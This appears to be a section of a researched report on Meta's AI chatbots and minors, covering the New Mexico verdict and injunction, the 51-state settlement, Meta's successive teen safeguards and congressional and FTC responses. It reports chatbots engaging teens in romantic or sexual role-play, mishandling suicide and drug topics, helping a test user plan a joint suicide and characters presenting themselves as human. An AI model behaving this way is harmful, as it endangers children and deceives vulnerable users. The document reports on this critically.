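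One possible reason is that the jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of Facebook and Instagram. Lawyers often try to exclude evidence that might turn jurors against a company without helping them answer that question. A message about romantic AI characters could well have had that effect. But the chatbots were inside the apps that Meta had presented as safe for teenagers, so evidence about them was not obviously irrelevant.

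Meta does not seem to have kept the subject entirely out of the trial. Two weeks in, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) covered testimony about tests of a chatbot product. Axios watched the testimony on a video service that, according to Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026), shows only what happens in the jury's presence, so the jurors very probably heard it.

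The tests show that Meta could check for this kind of failure before a launch, which makes the failures in its released products harder to excuse. But they covered an unreleased product, so they are not evidence about the conversations teenagers had with the chatbots Meta did release. If Meta held the product back because of the results, the tests worked as intended.

### The jury's verdict in March

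Most of the evidence the jury heard was about social media. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* lists testimony from Meta executives, engineers, former employees turned whistleblowers, psychiatric experts and local teachers. Some of the teachers had dealt with sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to release sexual images of a child. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for less than a day after a trial of nearly seven weeks.

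On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, 75,000 times. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

The judge told jurors to decide how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had known. Their figure of 75,000 is therefore not a count of abused children or harmful chats. The First Judicial District Court's account of the verdict includes no separate finding about chatbots, and we can't tell whether the testimony about them affected the total.

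Stone said that Meta disagreed with the verdict and would appeal, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*.

### What the August ruling found about chatbots

The second phase of the case had no jury. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard evidence in May 2026 on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community. Meta's lawyers used a standard example, a factory that pollutes a town's air, to argue for limits on what a court could order. Biedscheid accepted the comparison in his ruling of 6 August, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

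The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address mental health harms linked to social media, in addition to the jury's $375 million. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The judge set none of it aside for harm from chatbots.

The findings of fact contain one paragraph about chatbots, among findings on how Instagram and Facebook bring adults and children into contact. In it, Biedscheid found that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". He relied on Brian Levine's testimony, citing about eight pages of a transcript of more than 21,600 pages.

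Biedscheid found that sexualised use occurs and is harmful. He did not estimate how often it happened or find that it had contributed a particular share of the state's mental health crisis. He also did not rule on who at Meta had approved romantic chatbots. The state made the messages from early 2024 public as evidence, but the ruling never mentions Zuckerberg, Sinha, Clegg or Antigone Davis, so there is still no judge's finding about what the messages prove.

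Biedscheid discussed chatbots again when he explained what Meta had to change. Meta had argued for much of both phases that teenagers often get around its age checks and other safety tools. But he wrote that the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using chatbots as intended. He concluded that Meta should have expected adolescents and others to use chatbots maliciously or mischievously, in ways that harm themselves or other people.

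That reasoning also rebuts Meta's complaint that the Journal's reporters had manipulated its products, especially since Meta had told the same court that teenagers were determined to get around its safeguards.

### The restrictions he ordered

Meta must "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots. This is stricter than the limit attributed to Zuckerberg in 2024, because it covers romance without explicit sex and includes 17-year-olds. It applies to the assistant as well as the characters, since the wording covers chatbots in general.

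Meta must also stop adults in New Mexico from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualised or romantic interaction with someone under 18. This would rule out the childlike characters that Sinha and Davis had objected to.

Read literally, the word "discusses" would stop a mother from asking Meta AI how to recognise that a coach is grooming her daughter, or an adult from talking about abuse they suffered as a child. Biedscheid probably did not intend this. Meta's 2025 guidelines for its contractors were better on this point because they allowed a chatbot to provide information about abuse but not to act it out.

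A larger gap is that the order applies to Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp from all his measures because it does not recommend posts or strangers to teenagers, and he considered such recommendations the main source of harm. But this reason has little to do with chatbots, since Meta AI is also built into WhatsApp and a 15-year-old can start a conversation with it there without any recommendation.

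It also does not cover some of the most dangerous conversations in Common Sense Media's tests. The chatbot section has no requirements about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and does not prohibit a character from telling a child that it is a real person.

The restrictions work only if Meta knows which users are under 18. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep improving its age predictions, and to treat a user as a minor when it believes the person is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age. He held that federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to demand personal data from children. A teenager whom Meta's systems mistake for an adult could therefore still use the chatbots available to adults.

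The company must also work out who is in New Mexico. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, suggested using a device's IP address, which gives an approximate location, and thought this would work reasonably well (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

The order's word "prevent" sets a demanding standard for a language model, because developers can only make bad answers less likely. Biedscheid did not set a maximum failure rate or prescribe a test for the chatbots, though elsewhere in the order he required Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5%. Meta and the state may end up disputing whether one romantic reply violates the order or whether the state has to show a pattern.

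The state had asked for an independent child safety monitor, but Biedscheid refused, mainly because the state's proposal was too vague. Meta must instead report to the court and the state every June and December on how it is complying with each measure. If the state thinks Meta is breaking the order, it can go back to the judge. Reports written by the company are a weak check on chatbot behaviour unless the state also runs its own test conversations.

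### When the restrictions apply

The obligations last five years from 6 August 2026, the day the order was entered. But according to Huamani and Schuettler, Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and has said it will appeal.

An appeal could postpone much of this. The First Judicial District Court ruled that the five years would stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a supersedeas bond, which is security that a losing party provides while it appeals. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication about advertising, concluded that the compliance period might not run for some time. The ruling does not specify whether Meta would have to restrict its chatbots during such a pause. The day after the ruling, Torrez said that appeals could take "months, if not years", and that he would urge the judge to make Meta pay while the dispute over the other changes continued, according to KANW (2026),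 a New Mexico radio station.

On appeal, Meta may be able to argue that the chatbot restrictions conflict with free speech protections or with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithms, autoplay or endless scrolling, partly because doing so could conflict with both. The chatbot order restricts the content of conversations directly, yet he did not discuss either protection in that part of the ruling. The state has a good reply on Section 230, since Meta's model, rather than its users, writes the chatbot's answers. But the ruling leaves open the legal question that Evelyn Douek raised about text a company generates itself.

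Even if the restrictions survive, they will be a small part of the case. The summary of reforms in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists age checks, time limits, protection against sextortion and several other measures, but no chatbot restrictions.

### The multistate settlement

A separate case ended less than three weeks after the New Mexico ruling. States had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial opened in California on 18 August 2026. Eight days later a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement that did not include New Mexico.

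Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement would set a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and block their use between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent could lift either restriction. It would also hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and require an independent auditor.

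The California summary contains no term about chatbots. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that Torrez said he had hoped a national settlement would match New Mexico's protections, including its "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". Torrez had an interest in presenting his own result as stronger, but California's list of terms supports him on this point.

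The settlement could still affect the chatbots indirectly. Meta would have to use stronger measures to detect users under 18, which would help it identify teenagers who have given a false adult birth date. A ban on misleading statements about its safety features might also cover claims about chatbot safety, depending on how the final text defines those features. The agreement would not take effect until the federal court approved it, which it had not done when the states announced the deal on 26 August.

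## What Meta changed, from April 2025 to the pause

Meta made or promised six changes to its chatbots for teenagers before any court ordered a change. The first, in spring 2025, limited sexual role-play, and the last, in January 2026, blocked teenagers from using AI characters. Outsiders did some testing of the early changes but hardly any of the later ones. Meta did not release before-and-after figures for any of the changes.

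### April 2025: limits on sexual role-play

Meta made its first change in response to The Wall Street Journal's tests. After the reporters presented their findings, the company gave accounts registered to teenagers their own version of Meta AI, which refused to go beyond kissing. Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots*, wrote that Meta acted after the Journal's report, but the Journal's article already described the new version, so Meta must have introduced it before the findings were public.

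The change addressed explicit sex but not romance, so a 14-year-old could still have a chatbot as a boyfriend or girlfriend if the story stopped before explicit sex. It did not protect teenagers who had registered with an adult's birth date, and it did not solve the problems with suicide, eating disorders and drugs that Common Sense Media reported that August.

This is the best tested of the six changes. The Journal's reporters tried the new version, and Common Sense Media's testers later found the filtering of sexual content much better, though incomplete.

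### Could teenagers reach user-created characters?

Reports conflict on whether teenagers could use characters made by other members of the public. The Journal reported a plan from late 2024 to bar registered teen accounts from them, and in April 2025, 404 Media found AI Studio closed to such accounts. But four months later, MediaPost listed sexualised user-made chatbots such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" among the characters Meta was now putting off limits to teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) also described this as a new restriction, which would have been unnecessary if the earlier bar had worked.

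One possible explanation is that the bar covered only part of the product. 404 Media tested AI Studio, but users could also find characters through the messaging features on Instagram and Facebook. A teenager who got an error message in AI Studio might still have seen "Step Mom" among the suggested chats.

The August articles may also have overstated what teenagers could reach. Neither describes a test in which a registered teen account opened one of these two characters, and both may have used them only as examples of what was on Meta's platforms. Common Sense Media's testers did use teen accounts to talk to characters that summer, but at least one of those characters, "Older bro Zach", was Meta's own, so a bar on user-created characters would not have affected it.

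The partial bar seems more likely. Meta's spokesperson told reporters in August that it was "limiting teen access to a select group of AI characters for now", which suggests that teenagers could use more of them before then. But Meta has not explained what it blocked in the spring, and the conflict can't be settled without a test from a teen account between April and August.

### August 2025: new rules and interim measures

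In early August, after Reuters sent questions, Meta removed the passages in its Content Risk Standards that allowed romantic role-play with children. It did not change its rules on romance with adults.

Nobody outside Meta could test this change separately, because a chatbot's replies do not show which version of the rules its trainers used. The revised guidelines that leaked in September confirm that contractors received the new standard.

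On 29 August, two weeks after the Reuters article and a day after Common Sense Media's assessment, Meta announced measures that went further. It would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and to direct them to expert resources instead. It would also limit teenagers to characters that promoted education and creativity. According to MediaPost, the measures would reach all teen accounts in English-speaking countries over the next few weeks. Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called them "interim changes". The Decoder reported that she also admitted the previous guidelines had been inadequate.

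The list of topics left out drugs, although both Meta AI and the characters had role-played about them with Common Sense Media's testers. Meta also did not promise to stop characters from telling teenagers that they were human. A rule against discussing suicide can do harm if the chatbot applies it clumsily, because a teenager who confides in it and gets a phone number and a change of subject may conclude that the topic is shameful. Meta seems to have accepted this later, since in 2026 it was working with clinicians to stop Meta AI from ending such conversations too abruptly.

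Common Sense Media tested again on 12 September, two weeks after the announcement, and still got harmful answers. These results are weak evidence about the finished measures, because Meta had said it would need a few weeks to introduce them. A November test with the same prompts as in August would have been more useful, but the four-chatbot comparison the group released that month used different scenarios.

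### 14 October 2025: limits inspired by film ratings

Under Meta's next change, Instagram would by default show teenagers only what they might see in a film rated PG-13. Parents already knew this American rating, which warns them that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, summed up the change as no sex, drugs or dangerous stunts, and reported that the limits would also cover AI chats. Teenagers would need a parent's permission to loosen the limits.

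Meta aimed to stop its chatbots from giving teenagers answers that would feel out of place in such a film. Three days later, Mosseri and Wang wrote that Meta had begun to introduce this in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They did not say when it would reach other countries or languages.

The comparison with films is inexact, because raters watch a finished film, but nobody has seen a chatbot's reply before the teenager asks for it. After reaching an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body behind the American film ratings, Meta added a note to its announcement in April 2026. The note said that the association had not helped to write the settings, did not rate any content on Instagram and did not endorse the system.

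A film standard also fits romantic role-play badly. Many films for 13-year-olds show two teenagers falling in love, but the audience only watches. A chatbot can play a 13-year-old's boyfriend and speak to her using only lines that would be acceptable in such a film. The ban on romance with teenagers therefore had to come from Meta's other rules. The film standard was more useful for subjects the August list had left out, particularly drugs.

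It is unclear how well the new limits worked, because the conversations in Common Sense Media's November comparison are undated and may predate the limits.

### 17 October 2025: the parental controls

Three days after the film-rating announcement, Mosseri and Wang promised parents three new controls:

1. Parents would be able to turn off all of their teen's one-on-one chats with AI characters.
2. Parents who did not want to go that far would be able to block individual characters.
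3. Parents would get "insights" into the topics their teen discussed with AI characters and with Meta AI. They would not be able to read the conversations.

Meta planned to introduce the controls first on Instagram in early 2026, again in English and in the same four countries. It presented them as an addition to its supervision tools, which already let parents see whether their teen was chatting with AI characters and limit time on an app to as little as 15 minutes a day. That limit covers everything in the app, so a parent who used it to cut down on chatbots would also have cut down on messages from friends.

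By October, Meta said that teenagers could use only a limited group of characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. This made blocking individual characters more practical. When teenagers could choose from thousands, a child who lost access to one flirtatious character could quickly find another.

Parents could not turn off Meta AI. Meta's reason was that the assistant would "remain available to offer helpful information and educational opportunities", with protections suited to the teen's age. The teenagers Pew surveyed did use chatbots mostly to look things up and do schoolwork. That is a reason to leave the assistant on by default, but not to deny the choice to a parent whose child has an eating disorder. Some of the worst test results had come from Meta AI itself. The off switch removed only the chatbots with names and back stories, though a parent who used it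 might reasonably have believed that it removed the danger.

The controls would help only parents who had set up supervision, even for the characters. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reports that the number of American teens enrolled in supervision more than doubled in a year, but does not give the total. If only 2% had been enrolled at the start, doubling that would still leave nearly all teens without supervision.

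Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children and harmful product design, complained that Meta's August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general was "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features", according to Gioino. The complaint was about social media, but it applies at least as well to the chatbots, because an unsafe character is still unsafe for a 14-year-old whose parents have never opened the settings.

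Meta had not released the controls on AI characters when it announced the pause, so nobody could test them. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) carries a correction clarifying that the controls had not been released. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* reports that Meta now planned to build them into the next version of the characters.

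### 23 January 2026: the pause

Meta announced the pause in an update to its October post. It wrote that it had started building a new version of its AI characters and was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally" in the meantime. Access would end "in the coming weeks" for users who had given a teenager's birth date and for users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction marked as probable teens. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that adults would keep the characters, and Meta gave no date for the teenagers' version.

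The pause was probably more reliable than any of the earlier measures because it stopped children from opening the characters, so it did not depend on how a language model behaved. But a 15-year-old whom Meta took for an adult could still use the characters.

Teenagers could also still use Meta AI, which ran on the same model as the characters, so they could try to get it to imitate one. Whether it agreed to play a romantic partner would again depend on its training and filters. The pause removed the characters that Meta and its users had designed, including any that started flirting unprompted.

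A tester could easily check whether the pause worked by registering an account with a teenager's age and looking for characters, much as 404 Media did with AI Studio. Articles reporting the announcement could not include such a check because the pause had not yet begun. Checking whether Meta also caught teenagers who posed as adults would be much harder, because a test account run by an adult doesn't behave like a teenager's.

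### Did the reports cause the controls and the pause?

Journalists have usually presented the controls and the pause as results of the reports about harmful conversations. Engadget wrote that Meta had worked on the controls "following reports" about its characters, and described the pause as part of the same sequence of events. Meta did not mention the reports in its posts. Mosseri and Wang presented the controls as help for busy parents, and in the later update Meta attributed the pause to the new version.

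Meta's changes of April and August 2025 were almost certainly linked to the reports. Meta made the April changes after hearing from the Journal and removed the passages on children after hearing from Reuters. The interim measures came so soon after the Reuters article and Common Sense Media's assessment that they were very likely related.

The evidence on the parental controls is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. Meta's own staff had pushed for such controls in early 2024 and failed, yet the company had changed its mind by October 2025. Better technology is unlikely to be the reason, because an off switch for a chatbot was no harder to build in 2024. But by October 2025 the public had read about the Journal's tests and the leaked rules, senators were demanding documents, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry.

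Fairplay's executive director, Josh Golin, put more weight on the lawmakers. He told Ortutay that Meta's announcements about the film-rating limits were about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and reassuring worried parents. Meta was trying to influence legislation at the time. In August, MediaPost noted Meta's support for two California political committees set up to block or alter bills on AI and social media. This is evidence of a motive, but it does not prove that the motive led to the controls, and Meta could have wanted both to avoid a law and to make its product safer.

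The political pressure on Meta came partly from the reports. Senator Hawley wrote to Meta the day after the Reuters article, and because of it. If Meta then built parental controls to satisfy senators, the article was still one of the causes. Nothing Meta has published shows whether it would have acted on the reports without the threat of legal consequences.

The pause is the hardest of the changes to explain. Meta said it was building a new version, which may be true but doesn't explain why teenagers had to stop using the characters in the meantime. Companies normally keep the old version of a product running while they develop the next one, and Meta did so for adults.

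*Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the new characters would give age-appropriate answers and stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies. But Meta had said in October that teenagers' existing characters were already limited to those topics, which makes the pause more puzzling. Either the existing limits were not working well enough, though Meta did not admit this, or the topics were not the reason for the pause.

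A more mundane explanation is that Meta was about to miss its own early 2026 deadline for the controls. If it planned to replace the characters anyway, building controls for the old ones would have been wasted work, but leaving teenagers on them without the promised controls would have looked bad. Closing the characters to teenagers would have avoided both problems. The update is consistent with this explanation, since it assured parents that the controls would apply to the latest version.

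The approaching trial in New Mexico is another plausible reason for the pause. Jury proceedings began on 2 February, ten days after the announcement, and Oreskovic pointed out the timing. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep chatbots out of the trial, and the company must have known that the state held its internal messages about them, so it had reason to see the subject as a risk. With the pause in place, Meta could at least say that teenagers were losing access to the characters.

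The jury was concerned with what Meta had told the public in earlier years, which the pause could not change. The pause was potentially more useful in the second phase, when the judge had to decide what still needed fixing. In his August ruling, Chief Judge Biedscheid wrote that Meta had "made significant improvements to adolescent protections on its platforms" during the litigation. He did not find that the lawsuit had caused these improvements, and he was referring to the platforms in general. He still restricted the chatbots, so the pause did not persuade him that an order was unnecessary.

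Meta's competitors were also adding restrictions for minors. Character.AI, the best-known companion app, announced a ban on minors in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted to set a precedent and claimed to be going further than its peers. OpenAI announced new age checks for ChatGPT in the week of Meta's pause. Character.AI's ban gave Meta less reason to fear losing teenagers to that app, and increased the risk that Meta would be seen as the large company that still offered them characters.

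The date does little to separate these explanations, because Meta could have acted in late January either out of worry about the trial or because it had promised new controls for early in the year. Internal messages about the decision could settle the matter, but the ones New Mexico made public date mostly from early 2024. The reports probably contributed to the pause, since without them the characters would have drawn much less scrutiny and Meta might not have promised new controls, but it goes too far to say that the reports alone caused it.

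### The position in December 2026

Meta has delivered the third of the three controls it promised in October 2025, for the assistant. Since April 2026, parents who supervise a teen on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger have been able to see a tab listing the topics the teen raised with Meta AI in that app over the past week. Meta first launched the tab in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and planned to add other countries within weeks. The announcement did not include WhatsApp, where Meta AI is also available.

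Parents see broad topics, such as "Health and Wellbeing", and can tap one to see categories within it, such as fitness or mental health. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* says the list shows at most ten topics, is also visible to teenagers, and doesn't include the teen's messages or the chatbot's replies. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer, which is sensible because a refused question may be the one a parent most needs to know about.

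The list of topics protects the teenager's privacy but tells the parent little. A topic such as "mental health" could mean a psychology essay or a crisis. Meta's published examples of topics do not include relationships, so it is unclear what a parent would see after a romantic conversation. Meta also provides questions, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, to help parents start a conversation about AI. These may be more useful than the list if the child is willing to talk.

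Meta added a more specific tool for suicide and self-harm in July 2026. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* describes an AI system that looks for conversations in which a teen may be at risk, including ones with subtle references to self-harm. A person reviews each flagged chat before Meta alerts the supervising parent, and Meta sends the alert even if the teen's intention is ambiguous. The alerts began on Instagram in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and Meta promised them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year. Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seemed to be in immediate danger.

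The alerts address one of the worst findings of 2025, that Meta AI often failed to respond properly to a teenager in crisis. They can bring in an adult when the chatbot replies poorly, but they don't make its replies safer. Human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time, and Meta gave no target for how quickly an alert should arrive. The alerts don't cover eating disorders. They also don't help a child without a supervising parent, and for some children, such as those being abused at home, a message to the parent could make things worse.

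Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to review Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Such a review could show whether the chatbot had improved since Common Sense Media's assessment. Meta published one psychologist's praise for the rigour of the process, but not the share of responses the clinicians judged appropriate.

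In the same announcement, Meta extended a stricter setting, called Limited Content, to Meta AI. Parents can choose it to make the assistant refuse a wider range of requests. Under the default setting, Meta now trains the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers, a clear improvement on the April 2025 version, which let such conversations go as far as kissing. Parents still cannot turn the assistant off.

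In October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, which the earlier tools had not covered. A teenager avoiding a parent's attention on Instagram could previously have opened that app and talked to the same assistant. Hutchinson reported that parents there can see a week's topics and choose Limited Content. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the expansion as global.

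Meta does not appear to have brought AI characters back for teenagers, so the controls for turning off and blocking characters currently have no use. Meta has not announced that it has given up on the teenagers' version, but in August 2026 it stopped people from creating or editing characters in AI Studio, which suggests that characters are not a priority. If they do return, the court's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors would protect teenagers only if it survives Meta's appeal, and only in New Mexico, a limit PBS noted of the order's safeguards. Teenagers elsewhere would depend on Meta's own rules and any laws their legislators had passed by then.

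## How lawmakers, attorneys general and regulators responded

Two US senators wrote to Meta three days after The Wall Street Journal published its test conversations in April 2025. State attorneys general, more senators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed, while legislators in Washington and California worked on bills about chatbots and children. Most of these officials could ask Meta for information but not make it change its chatbots. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on how chatbots may talk with minors.

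### Letters to Meta

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent Meta the first letter on 29 April (Blackburn and Blumenthal, 2025). Relying on the Journal's article, they told Meta to stop offering chatbots that could hold "any form of sexual or romantic conversation with minors", and gave it until 13 May to supply records of how it had made its decisions. Their demand went further than Meta's fix, because the new version of Meta AI for teen accounts still allowed conversations involving kissing. Meta did not promise anything as broad until late August.

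The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and 27 other states wrote to Meta on 27 May, also relying mainly on the Journal. They asked six yes-or-no questions, including whether users under 18 could still have sexual or romantic role-play with Meta AI, and set a deadline of 10 June. A truthful public answer would have told parents in June that romantic role-play was still available to teenagers. The public learned from Reuters in August that Meta's rules had permitted it.

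The Reuters article prompted a second round of letters. Ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025), led by the Democrat Brian Schatz and including two Republicans, sent eleven questions on 19 August and asked for answers by 1 September. They wanted Meta to commit to preventing its chatbots from attempting romantic relationships with children, and to name the people or teams who had approved its original policies. They also asked for more visible notices that the characters are not human, and asked what Meta thought was the maximum time a minor should spend with a chatbot.

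Later that month the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions wrote to 13 AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* reports that the attorneys general singled out Meta, citing both Reuters and the Journal. The letter was mainly a warning, and it told the companies that they had a legal obligation to children "as consumers". Attorneys general enforce state consumer protection laws, and New Mexico was already suing Meta under one.

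On 8 September, Markey (2025) made the broadest demand, that Meta close all its chatbots to minors, including the assistant, until it could show that they would not endanger children's privacy or safety. He also asked Meta to provide a copy of the Content Risk Standards and an account of how staff had used them by 29 September. He relied mainly on Reuters.

Markey had first asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots in September 2023, the month it launched them. Meta replied a month later and confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations, but according to Markey it ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users. He concluded that Meta was either hiding such research or not doing it.

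No reply to any of the five letters of 2025 seems to have been published, though Meta may have answered some privately. On 29 August, three days before the deadline set by Schatz's group, Meta partly addressed the letters by saying it would train its chatbots not to talk about romance with teenagers. This was close to the commitment the senators sought in their first question, but Meta could make the change without disclosing who had approved the old rules.

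Some senators weakened their case by misusing survey results. Schatz's group wrote that over 70% of teens already used generative AI chatbots, and Hawley later wrote that more than 70% of American children were "now using" them. The figure came from a Common Sense Media survey and was the share of teenagers who had ever used an AI companion. It didn't measure how many children under 13 used chatbots, or how many teenagers used Meta's.

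### Inquiries that could compel answers

Hawley opened an investigation on 15 August 2025 as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. In a letter to Meta, he demanded every version of the rules, a list of the products they governed, red-team reports and incident logs. He also told the company to preserve relevant messages, including those on personal devices that staff used for work. The letter was not a subpoena, but Meta had more reason to comply because Senate committees can subpoena companies that refuse to cooperate.

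Hawley also wanted drafts and statements in which Meta described the safety of its chatbots for minors to users, advertisers, Congress and the FTC. With those and the incident logs, investigators could compare what Meta knew about its chatbots with what it was telling people at the time, which the leaked rules alone do not allow.

A month later Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and a new one to Meta, all due on 17 October. Zuckerberg had turned down a chance to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025). Meta began handing over documents that autumn, but the subcommittee does not appear to have published them or a report on them. The public has learned far more about Meta's decisions from New Mexico's lawsuit.

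In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, who had signed the states' letter in May, announced his own investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI. His office issued civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable orders to produce information. Paxton said he was concerned that the companies might be misleading children by presenting chatbots as a source of mental health care. His inquiry was closer to the problems Common Sense Media found when its testers posed as teenagers in crisis than to the Journal and Reuters reports, which were mostly about romance and sex.

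The FTC's inquiry could produce the most useful evidence. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the commission to order companies to supply information for a study, without a specific law-enforcement purpose. In September 2025, the commission voted 3-0 to send such orders to Meta Platforms, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). PPC Land (2025) reported that each company had 45 days from receiving its order to respond.

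The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after launch. It also asked how they enforce their age limits and what they do with personal information from the conversations. The FTC cannot force Meta to close a chatbot through this 6(b) study, but it could open a separate case later.

*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) describes the figures the commission wanted for each age group, including how many people use companion chatbots, how long they spend with them, and which characters are most popular. The commission also asked how common sexually themed conversations with minors are. Holyoak cited the Journal's article as one reason for her concern.

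Those figures could show how many teenagers used Meta's AI characters, which nobody outside the company knows and which is the largest gap in the public evidence. They could also be checked against Meta's claim that 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to minors contained sexual content, though a count of the minors affected would be more useful than another count of replies.

The commission does not appear to have published findings from the study. It gave no timeline, according to Lennett, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years to produce a public report. If the report came out in 2028, a child who was 14 when Reuters published Meta's rules would already be 17, though the report would still be useful to researchers.

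### The Senate hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", on 16 September 2025. Three parents described what had happened to their children in cases involving Character.AI and ChatGPT. Their testimony was evidence of what chatbots can do to children, but it did not show harm by Meta's products.

Torney provided the evidence about Meta by presenting Common Sense Media's test conversations. He called Meta "a case study in corporate irresponsibility" and argued that neither small adjustments nor voluntary commitments would solve the problem. His group's retest of Meta AI four days earlier gave that argument some support.

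### Bills in Congress

In October 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, the strictest of the main federal bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026), the bill would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions. Chatbots would have to tell all users that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. A company would face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with a minor or solicited a minor to commit self-harm or violence.

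Meta's AI characters easily fit the description of a companion. The assistant's status is less clear, because most teenagers use it to look things up. It will play a romantic partner if its training and filters let it, but Meta could argue that this does not make it a companion. The ban on companions would at least avoid the weakness in Meta's old rules, which drew the line only at sex.

More than 400 parents wrote to the committee in support of the bill, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns to regulate technology companies. The mothers of Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT, attended the vote. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill since.

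The House took a milder approach, passing the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The package includes the SAFE BOTs Act, a chatbot bill. In March, Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reported that this bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting, and stop posing as doctors or therapists. These three requirements would not prevent chatbots from holding romantic conversations with minors.

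The KIDS Act could also make some state protections harder to enforce. New York's attorney general and 44 others warned in May that the bill might limit the states' power to apply stronger rules. In an article reproduced by the Office of Representative Lieu, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez says this warning strongly influenced her decision to vote against the bill. Bernard (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the package was unlikely to pass the Senate.

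In the summer of 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own set of bills, including the CHATBOT Act. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* describes a parental consent requirement and family accounts that would let parents oversee a child's use of chatbots. According to the Office of Senator Curtis, the committee added several duties for companies, including preventing chatbots from giving minors obscene material or materially assisting them in planning or attempting suicide. The suicide provision would cover the worst of Common Sense Media's findings, in which one of Meta's chatbots helped a test user plan a joint suicide.

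Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House, whose package several senators had called "toothless". Congress had not resolved the difference by mid-November. Any bills it does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

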